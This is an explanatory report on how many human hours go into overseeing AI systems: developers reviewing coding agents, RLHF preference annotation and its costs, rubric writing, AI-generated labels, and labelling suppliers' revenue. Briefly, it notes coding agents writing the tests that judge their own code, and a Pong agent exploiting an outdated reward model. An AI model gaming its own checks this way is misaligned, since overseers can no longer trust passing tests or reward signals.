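# The Human Labour Cost of Overseeing and Correcting AI Systems

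## What counts as oversight labour, and how are the hours added up?

Oversight labour is the time people spend judging, watching, correcting or approving what an AI system does. Some of it comes before release, when paid workers label data and rank a model's answers so that developers can train on the results. Some comes during use, when a programmer reads code that an AI system wrote, an operator takes over from a stuck robot, or an office worker approves an email before the software sends it. Companies buy some of this time under contract, and the price appears on an invoice. People with other jobs do much of the rest during their working day, and nobody records it separately. Counting hours also leaves out the cost of escaped defects, which are errors that remain in the work after review.

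### Where human time enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person says which is better. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The reward model replaces human raters for the rest of the training, which needs far more judgments than people supplied.

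An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, without a prompt for each step. For example, a coding agent can search a company's code, edit several files, run the tests and try again if they fail. Studies differ on what counts as an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also requires the system to plan on its own, and excludes tools that only auto-complete code.

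Human time enters at eight points, and each has its own natural unit:

| Kind of work | What the person does | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | Drafts guidelines for annotators, or rules and plans for an agent | A guideline, rules file or plan |
| Annotation | Attaches a label, score or ranking to data or to a model's output | A label or comparison |
| Checking annotators | Repeats a sample of the labels and settles disagreements | A rechecked label |
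| Watching | Follows a running system, ready to step in | An hour of operation |
| Intervention | Blocks, replaces or takes over an action while the system runs | An intervention |
| Approval | Accepts or refuses an action or plan that the system proposes | A request |
| Review | Decides whether a finished output is acceptable | A finished output |
| Repair | Changes the output, or sends it back and reviews it again | A correction |

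*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 survey of agents, would add the investigation of incidents. It also argues that an hour at one of these points of oversight does not replace an hour at another, because the person sees different information at each. Someone who approves a high-level plan, for example, cannot catch a wrong value in a single command.

### What developers do when they supervise agents

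Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The researchers sorted the oversight work into four forms, two of which come before the agent has done anything.

Developers begin with a priori control, to use the study's term. They change the agent's settings, list the things it must never delete, and keep a file of standing instructions that one of them described as constantly in need of improvement. Next is co-planning, in which they draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces that they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code by hand to show what they want. They do this largely to save time later, since a mistake in a plan is easier to fix than one in finished code. But they often don't know in advance how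 much guidance the agent needs, or when guiding it takes more effort than it saves.

Real-time monitoring was rare, and most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. The researchers suspect that this follows from how the work was planned, because the pieces were so small on production software that the agent typically finished within about a minute. When developers did see an agent going wrong, they could not reliably redirect it. One developer described having to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. An intervention can therefore mean losing everything the agent had done up to that point.

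The developers spent most of the conversation on post hoc review. It is slow partly because the reviewer did not write the code. One developer who wanted a change as small as a font size spent "quite a bit of time" finding out how the program worked. Review is also repetitive, because after each fix the developers felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed other parts too. How much they read depended on the stakes. One approved every line of code for a production system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

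None of the developers in the study could review everything fully, so they took shortcuts. They took the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Those hours would count in full in a time log, even though the developer admitted to being unable to judge Go code.

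Tests are a weaker shortcut for checking code when the agent also writes them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, an argument for coding agents that people can steer and check, that such tests are no longer independent evidence. The user now has to check whether the tests capture what was wanted, as well as checking the code, so the work has shifted and may not have decreased.

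The interviews show clearly what kinds of work oversight involves, but not how many hours it takes. The 17 people interviewed were also heavy users at well-funded firms who gave agents small tasks in mid-2025. Agents were soon running for longer. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, its coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Watching agents may well take up a larger share of oversight time now than it did for the people interviewed.

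### The basic sum

For work that comes in separate items, the cost is a product of five factors:

cost = items judged × people per item × time per item × hourly wage × overhead

Items judged is the number of items a human reviews, which may be only a fraction of what the system produces. This number can differ substantially between systems with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so people had to review about a third more items for the first.

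The number of people per item is above one when a project collects several opinions on the same item, as is common in annotation. Time per item covers reading, thinking and deciding. For finished work, it is the review time, plus every further round if the output goes back for repair. The hourly wage should be the total the employer pays per hour, including any agency fee. That total can be well above what the worker receives. Overhead is a multiplier for paid time that produces no accepted judgments (training, reading guidelines, waiting, and redoing bad work).

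In an invented example, a company wants 10,000 preference comparisons. Three people judge each pair, each judgment takes two minutes, and an hour of labour costs $20. The 30,000 judgments take 1,000 hours and cost $20,000. Fifty annotators share the job, and each spends four paid hours on training and guidelines, which adds 200 hours in total. Waiting adds another 100 hours across the whole group, and rework adds 100 more. The company therefore pays for 1,400 hours, so the overhead factor is 1.4 and the total cost is $28,000, or $2.80 per comparison.

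If the same fifty people do only 1,000 comparisons, judging takes 100 hours and waiting and rework take 20, but training still takes 200. The overhead factor is 3.2, and each comparison costs $6.40. Overhead therefore varies with the number of comparisons, so one project cannot assume that another's factor applies. The remaining factors also affect each other, since annotators who hurry spend less time on each item but may create more rework.

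The formula does not fit watching, which has no separate items to count. The cost of watching is instead the hours of operation multiplied by the wage and the overhead, then divided by the number of machines that one person watches.

### Instruments for measuring the hours

Wages and item counts are usually on record. The time is the hard part, and researchers have four main ways of getting at it.

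Logged time comes from timestamps or screen recordings. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers working with an agent for up to two and a quarter hours. They assigned every moment to one of fourteen activities, with separate categories for watching the agent and reviewing its changes. They also sorted the developers into four groups, two of which had only one member, and watching took between 11% and 38% of the session depending on the group. Even data this detailed do not establish attention because, as Qiao and colleagues note, a person can leave a window open and look elsewhere, or read closely without touching anything.

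Estimating hours from logs without a recording takes more guesswork. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) estimates the human effort behind an automated coding project from 483 logged inputs. The total is about 7, 24 or 60 hours, depending on how long one assumes a person reads and thinks before each input. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, leaves out idle periods longer than two minutes, which excludes lunch breaks but could also exclude careful reading. Some of the best oversight doesn't show up in a keyboard log. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted hidden errors in an agent's code and gave it to 36 participants. Participants spent 62% of their time on the task without typing when they found and fixed the error, compared with 43% when they missed it.

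Oversight time is even harder to measure when agents run in the background. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial in which developers recorded their time on each task. Some worked on something unrelated while the agent was busy and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR (2026) judged the time records unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. Time spent in a tool is a poor substitute for such records because it doesn't separate oversight from other activity. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week in the tool, but that figure includes instructing, waiting, checking and everything else.

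A count of corrections or interventions is cheaper to collect and more treacherous. The number that an observer sees is roughly

corrections = actions × error rate × share of errors the human catches

The number of corrections can fall because the system has improved or because the supervisor is catching fewer errors. If a system takes 1,000 actions and gets 10% wrong, a person who catches 80% of the errors makes 80 corrections (again, the figures are invented). If the system improves until 5% of its actions are wrong, corrections fall to 40, and 10 errors escape. If the error rate stays at 10% but the person grows careless and catches only 40% of the errors, corrections also fall to 40, but 60 errors escape.

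A drop in human interventions can mean that the agent improved or that people missed more of its errors. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so improvement is the likelier explanation, though Anthropic gave no figure for missed errors. Among users in general, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Whether oversight appears to rise or fall with experience therefore depends on whether interruptions or approvals are counted.

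Counts also give very different acts the same weight. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it puts to them. An approved command may have cost one second and an approved plan ten minutes. (Anthropic was arguing for automated approvals at the time, and read the 97% as a sign of reflexive clicking. Most of the commands were probably safe as well.)

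Self-reports can capture work that isn't logged. In a 2026 survey at one company, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 people gave substantive answers about where they had lost time with coding agents. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of the answers, prompting and steering in 21%, and verifying in 18%. Such answers help show where time goes, but people are much less reliable at estimating how much. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median answer was that AI tools made people three times as fast. METR's own staff, who may have had its earlier trial in mind, gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group. That trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), recorded both developers' forecasts and measured times, and found that the AI tools of early 2025 made tasks take 19% longer.

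Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked and how confident they were. The confidence ratings were nearly useless, since participants who missed a hidden error still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only within the same person. Participants rated themselves higher on tasks where they spent longer than they usually did, but those with high ratings overall were no more thorough than those with low ones. Thoroughness ratings can therefore be used to compare a worker's checking at different times, but should not be used to compare workers.

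Workload questionnaires measure strain. The standard one is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. As *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes it, people rate a finished task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. The original version weights the scales for each person, but most researchers now use the raw ratings. The index can show that an hour of checking is more tiring than an hour of writing, which recording hours alone cannot. It does not measure hours or error rates. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) also reports the criticism that averaging the scales may hide important differences between them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), for example, participants predicted how demanding a task would be with AI help and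 then did it. The average score showed no difference between prediction and experience, but participants found the work harder than expected on three individual items, including mental demand.

Another approach is to have a model estimate how long the work took. Anthropic reports that in a pilot with METR, Claude's estimates correlated with developers' actual times. The correlation means that longer tasks tended to get longer estimates, but the estimates could still all be too low by half. METR has not yet published the details.

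Each measure has different faults, so it makes sense to collect several at once. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends recording the number of interventions, active time, review burden, the type of correction, and whether people accepted the result or rolled it back.

### Gross and net cost

The hours in the table above add up to the gross cost of oversight. People also check each other's work, as when a newspaper edits its reporters or a software team reviews its programmers, so the net cost counts only the hours of checking that using AI adds beyond this.

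Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer takes 120 minutes to write a change and a colleague takes 20 to review it. If an agent writes the change instead, people spend 25 minutes on instructions, 30 on review and 15 on repair, so the gross oversight time is 70 minutes. The team would have spent 20 minutes on review anyway, so the net oversight time is 50 minutes. In return, the agent saves the developer 120 minutes of writing.

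*Avatar Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the overall balance by dividing the human burden with the AI system by the human burden without it. Here the ratio is 70/140, or 0.5. At 1 the system saves no human effort, and above 1 it creates more than it removes. The proposal also counts the difficulty of the decisions and the load of being accountable for them as part of the burden, so a ratio of minutes alone is a simplification.

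The distinction between gross and net labour hardly matters for annotation. Nobody would rank a chatbot's answers if there were no chatbot, so nearly all of that labour is net, though developers can spread it over every later use of the model. The distinction matters a great deal for agents, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. An agent's speed may lead a team to make three changes instead of one, so that reviewers spend 90 minutes instead of 20. Whether the extra 70 minutes count as net labour depends on whether anyone wanted the other two changes. The time saved and the time spent can also belong to different people. The hours question in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* covered only the effect of respondents' own tool, so it left out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

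Calculating the net cost requires a baseline without AI, which is becoming harder to obtain. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

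## How much human time does it take to label and rank outputs for training?

Annotation is the easiest kind of oversight labour to count, because it comes in separate items and somebody usually pays for each one. In published work, choosing between two outputs takes a person from a few seconds to about seven minutes, depending mostly on how much there is to read. These times leave out overhead and repeat judgments. AI labels now cost less than a cent each and have replaced many human ones. Much of the remaining human work goes to experts, who take longer over each judgment and cost more per hour.

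### One comparison, from guideline to training data

OpenAI documented the process in unusual detail when it trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe how the researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early hires before drafting instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, where for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep annotators who were too slow or who disagreed with them too often.

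Annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how confident they were. Most comparisons went to one person, but 10–20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement and show annotators where they differed. The researchers also judged some pairs themselves, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers.

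The public dataset contains 64,832 comparisons, and the training set took "thousands of labeler hours" plus significant researcher time. Even 2,000 hours, the least that "thousands" could mean, would average nearly two minutes per comparison.

The comparison enters training as a pair of outputs, one chosen and one rejected. The reward model gives each a score r, and training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

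where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen output scores well above the other. This formula ignores how confident the annotator was, so most of the nine-point scale goes unused at this stage.

Companies that buy comparisons from a vendor go through similar steps under a contract. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated in 2026, gives the example of a small contract with six weeks of weekly deliveries for about $500,000. The buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, which help the two sides settle the instructions. A buyer who discards a fifth of all comparisons pays 25% more for each one that remains.

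In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2024) observed two annotation centres in India and found that clients controlled what the centres counted, including working time and quality. The annotators' own judgment got little recognition in these counts, so recorded hours may leave out some of the thinking the work requires.

### How disagreement multiplies the cost

The annotators in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On one subset of the data, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the annotators' disagreement. The researchers reached about 95% agreement only in cases they had discussed.

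The usual remedy for annotator error is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If one annotator matches the researchers' choice with probability p, and three annotators make their mistakes independently, the majority matches with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 81% when p is 72%. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%, so tripling the labour raised agreement by five percentage points. The gain was smaller than the formula predicts, apparently because the annotators tended to go wrong on the same pairs.

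The researchers usually preferred to collect as many comparisons as possible, with one label each. This also had diminishing returns, since doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

Adjudication requires fewer judgments than asking three people about every pair. Two annotators judge each pair, and a third decides only where they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two match. At 72% agreement, 28% of pairs need the third person, so the average is 2.28 judgments per pair. At 60% agreement, it is 2.4. If the third person is a senior annotator who discusses each dispute at length, the disputed pairs can easily take more time than all the others combined.

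Agreement also depends on how different the two outputs are. In the summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained model. Meta saw a similar pattern with the chatbot described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its reward model for safety predicted the annotators' choice 94% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

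Repeating a judgment helps little if the annotator had no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In OpenAI's project, by contrast, leaving out annotators with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. The project's annotators judged summaries against a detailed written standard, which probably left less room for invented opinions.

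A developer can also try to use the labelling budget for the most informative judgments. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes models in which each annotator j has a reliability β_j. In the simplest version, the probability that annotator j prefers A to B is σ(β_j(r_A − r_B)). An annotator with β_j = 0 is guessing, and one with a high β_j nearly always picks the better output. The developer can then choose pairs and annotators together, but the estimates behind such choices may be poor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) selected the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most, and on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

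### Published counts and times since 2017

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. The average choice took 3 to 5 seconds. They used 700 choices for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, or less than a cent each.

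"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" found that labels can become outdated during training. If all the comparisons were collected at the start, the agent could later drift into behaviour that the reward model had never learned to judge. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Text takes longer to judge. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). To save reading time, it asked them to rank four to nine answers to the same request. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 requests, which implies between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from one ranking are closely related, so they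 provided less information than the same number of separate judgments. The reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were independent. The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, about the same as in the summarisation project.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and rated how much better the chosen one was. If each choice took a minute, the choices alone would have taken about 23,600 hours. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers from a newer version of the chat model.

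Meta also paid people to write example answers, but stopped at 27,540. The trained model's answers were often as good as the ones people wrote, so the company decided that comparisons were a better use of annotators' time. A year later, Meta brought back some of the writing. For part of the data behind *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators edited the answer they had chosen, which gave Meta a third, better answer to train on.

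More recent studies have timed individual judgments. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took an average of 57 seconds per item to judge answers for helpfulness, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. Explaining their reasons aloud afterwards took almost five minutes more. Longer answers take much longer to compare. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult request. Marking the passages they liked and disliked took only 36 seconds more, because they had already read the answers. The researchers could use the marked passages to generate about nine extra training pairs per comparison.

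A better interface can also save time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a tool for comparing groups of outputs at once. Ten experts gave 86.7% more preferences with the tool than they did by comparing outputs in pairs for the same amount of time, and their error rate was slightly lower (10.8% against 12.8%).

### Experts and scoring rubrics

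Lambert (2026) puts the price of one human preference at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, partly because many of the judges are specialists. More than half of the 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, came from specialists in science, programming or particular languages. Specialists' labels can still vary. Annotators from the vendor that handled most languages other than English gave more hedged judgments than those from the vendor that handled the rest, possibly because the two companies trained them differently.

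Expert time can make a small project cost as much as a far larger one, as two hypothetical projects show. In the first, three people each spend three minutes on each of 100,000 comparisons. This takes 15,000 hours and costs $300,000 at $20 an hour, or $3 per comparison. In the second, three experts each spend 65 minutes on each of 1,000 comparisons because the outputs are long professional documents. This takes 3,250 hours and costs $325,000 at $100 an hour, or $325 per comparison. Neither total includes overhead. If the third person judged only the pairs on which the first two disagreed, and those two agreed 72% of the time, the totals would fall to $228,000 and $247,000.

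At such prices, developers have a strong reason to use each expert judgment more than once. They can do this with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular request, such as "the response includes exactly five artifacts", often with a weight for each. An expert writes the rubric, and an AI judge uses it to score as many answers as training requires. If the expert instead compares two answers, the judgment directly covers only those two.

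Writing a good rubric is slow. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes the cost of expert-written rubrics as prohibitive. Its largest example is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues, almost ten per dialogue. Rubrics for training can be longer. The datasets in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) average 10.4 human-written criteria per general request and 18.0 per expert question in science or mathematics.

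The criteria also need checking. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in law and finance, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Each criterion had to test one thing and have a true-or-false answer that most readers would agree on. An independent expert then marked whether they agreed with each criterion.

Many projects now let an AI model write the first draft of a rubric. In *Xpertbench* (2026), experts turned the draft into detailed criteria, at least one other expert in the field reviewed them, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Rubrics that failed were revised until the reviewers were satisfied. Even with AI drafts, six experts spent about 150 hours revising and cross-checking the rubrics for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit PowerPoint presentations.

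The drafts seem fairly good. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, compared AI-generated rubrics with ones that the software's maintainers had written separately. The AI rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, while the maintainers' rubrics covered only 59.8% of the AI's 361. Many of the additional AI criteria were routine checks that reviewers tend to leave unstated, and the experts often agreed with them afterwards. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, or about one for every eight criteria. The experts still had to check the criteria that needed no change.

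### Clearer rules or higher pay?

A company that wants more accurate labels can improve its instructions or pay people for accuracy. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested both in an experiment with 307 people from an online labour platform. Each person judged whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were free of barriers for a wheelchair user.

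The researchers randomly assigned people to three kinds of instruction. One group received full rules, which allowed a doorstep of up to 2 centimetres and required ramps to have a handrail. Another received incomplete rules without these details. The third received only a general standard, that wheelchair users must be able to enter without another person's help. Within each group, some people could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly selected answers were correct.

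| Condition | Correct labels | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

The rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points and added 15% to the time, while the bonus raised accuracy by 1.9 points, added 27% to the time, and increased pay by up to two-thirds. Over 100,000 images, these averages would mean about 10,700 more correct labels for 11 extra hours with rules, compared with 1,900 more for 19 extra hours with the bonus. Accuracy with incomplete rules was 76.8%, barely better than with the general standard. Accuracy was highest, at 86.7%, when full rules were combined with a bonus, and the bonus had a statistically significant effect only in that combination.

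The comparison leaves out the cost of writing the rules, which could outweigh the gain for a small dataset. The design also favoured the rules, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone with only the general standard could not have known that a ramp without a handrail counted as a barrier. Laux and colleagues reply that people with the full rules still made mistakes, and that accessibility is a subject where a single standard is desirable. That is reasonable for entrances, but less so for preference comparisons about tone or values, where detailed rules can replace the opinions the developer wanted to collect.

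### Replacing human labels with AI labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same training process as RLHF, but an AI model makes the comparisons. The AI judge receives a request, two answers and usually some written principles, and picks the better answer. Anthropic introduced the term with Constitutional AI, in which people write the principles, called a constitution, and a model applies them.

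*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label for a Reddit summary cost $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human one. The AI figure includes OpenAI's GPT-4 fee for reading 830 tokens (short pieces of text) and writing 61. The researchers doubled that fee because they had to run each pair through the model in both orders, since AI judges can favour an answer for its position. Of the three judges they tested for this bias, the largest chose the same position after a swap in 18% of cases and the smallest in 56%. The human figure is based on a commercial price per word read, so it excludes researchers' time, training and repeat judgments. By 2026, Lambert put the cost of an AI label at less than $0.01, at most a hundredth of the cost of a human one.

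The AI labels matched human preferences less closely but trained models that were about as good. For summaries, a reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted new human choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on AI labels. But people comparing summaries from the two finished models preferred each equally often. Training on AI labels also worked about as well for helpful dialogue. In a safety test, people rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels.

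Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is random error, which averages out as a developer collects more labels. Bias pushes many labels in the same direction, so collecting more of them doesn't remove it. AI judges that share a bias can agree with each other and still be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time on 300 comparisons, while people agreed with each other almost 80% of the time. The AI judges also agreed with the human annotators in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, which is better evidence of their accuracy.

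Many developers combine human and automated labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, producing roughly 100,000 annotations at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. An automatic process then curated tens of millions of further pairs. The human-verified pairs made up a couple of percent of the total but accounted for most of the improvement.

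People still have to write the principles or rubrics, judge the cases that are too difficult for the AI, and audit the AI judge against human labels. An audit can be small. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of a random sample of 300 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, whether the judge labels ten thousand pairs or ten million. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,100 comparisons. However, the developer needs a new sample for each subject and each new judge, and finding rare but serious errors takes far more labels than estimating average agreement.

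## What do the labelling industry's figures show about total human effort?

Companies that sell human judgment to AI developers take in several billion dollars a year, and this revenue is the best public evidence of how much time people spend on the work. Revenue at Mercor, one large supplier, implies roughly two to nine million paid hours in the first half of 2026. It is unknown how many of those hours went to oversight, because these companies also sell exam problems, simulated software and other products that don't involve judging an AI system's output.

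### What the suppliers take in

Mercor contracts with lawyers, doctors and other specialists who write and grade material for AI developers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that its gross revenue, which includes the money it passes on to contractors, was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. By June, Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

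Handshake began as a job site for graduates and moved into AI training in 2025. Its gross revenue from that business reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion in spring 2026, up from $550 million in January, as The Information also reported. An annual rate scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year, so it can be well above what a fast-growing company earned over the past twelve months.

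The figures for Surge AI are less reliable. The company grew without outside investors, and its revenue is known mainly through secondary accounts. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) puts its 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion, and Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, gives $1.4 billion for 2025.

Scale AI's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million by most accounts, though a spokesperson put it at close to $1 billion, according to Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). Scale had expected to reach $2 billion in 2025. Then Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company, and OpenAI stopped buying from it. Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) calls 2025 the company's biggest year for revenue but gives no total. It also reports over $1 billion in "new business", which is different from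 revenue and includes software for companies and governments.

Turing, which started out supplying programmers, reported an annual rate of about $300 million when it raised money in March 2025.

| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million gross | First half of 2026 | Covers several products |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion gross, annual rate | Spring 2026 | Scaled up from a short period |
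| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Secondary source |
| Scale AI | $870 million to $1 billion | 2024 | Includes software for companies and governments |
| Turing | About $300 million, annual rate | Early 2025 | Old for such a fast-moving market |

Counting Mercor at its June rate, these add up to between five and six billion dollars a year. The figures cover different periods, so the sum is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

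### From revenue to hours

The conversion needs two more numbers:

paid hours = gross revenue × share paid to contractors ÷ average hourly pay

The share of revenue that goes to contractors is known fairly well. Mercor pays them about two-thirds. Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, summarises earlier reporting that Handshake kept about $300 million of its nearly $1 billion after paying contractors, and that Mercor kept $300–400 million of slightly more than $1 billion. Contractors therefore receive roughly 60% to 70%, which is between $368 million and $430 million of Mercor's $614 million.

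If contractors get two-thirds of what the client pays, an expert who earns $100 an hour costs the client $150.

Average pay is much harder to estimate. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for another specialist, but advertisements for rare experts are weak evidence of what most people earn. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, cite public estimates of $1 to $50 an hour across all kinds of annotation. Mercor's contractors are mostly specialists, so their average is probably $50 an hour or more, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near $400.

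| Average hourly pay | Hours if contractors get 60% | Hours if contractors get 70% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 7.4 million | 8.6 million |
| $100 | 3.7 million | 4.3 million |
| $170 | 2.2 million | 2.5 million |
| $400 | 0.9 million | 1.1 million |

At rates of $50 to $170 an hour, the total is 2.2 to 8.6 million hours. A full-time employee works about 1,000 hours in half a year, so this equals the work of 2,200 to 8,600 full-time employees. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the hourly rate, since raising the contractors' share from 60% to 70% changes the result by only a sixth.

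The number of people signed up is a poor guide to effort. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models" in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. Divided among five million people, even the highest estimate is less than two hours each for the half-year, and the pay is at most $86 each. Most of the network must have done very little or no paid work in that time.

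The range is wider still for the whole industry, because some suppliers rely on much cheaper labour. If the five suppliers take in $5 billion a year and pay two-thirds of it to workers (a guess in the case of Surge and Scale), that would buy about 33 million hours a year at an average of $100 an hour, or the work of 17,000 full-time people. At $10 an hour, it would buy 330 million hours, or the work of 170,000.

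Growth in revenue doesn't have to mean growth in hours either. Surge charged two to five times as much as Scale, according to TBPN Digest, so a client that moved its budget from Scale to Surge could have bought far fewer labels. A shift from general annotators to specialists has a similar effect. If average pay rises from $20 to $100 an hour, revenue can grow fivefold with no increase in hours.

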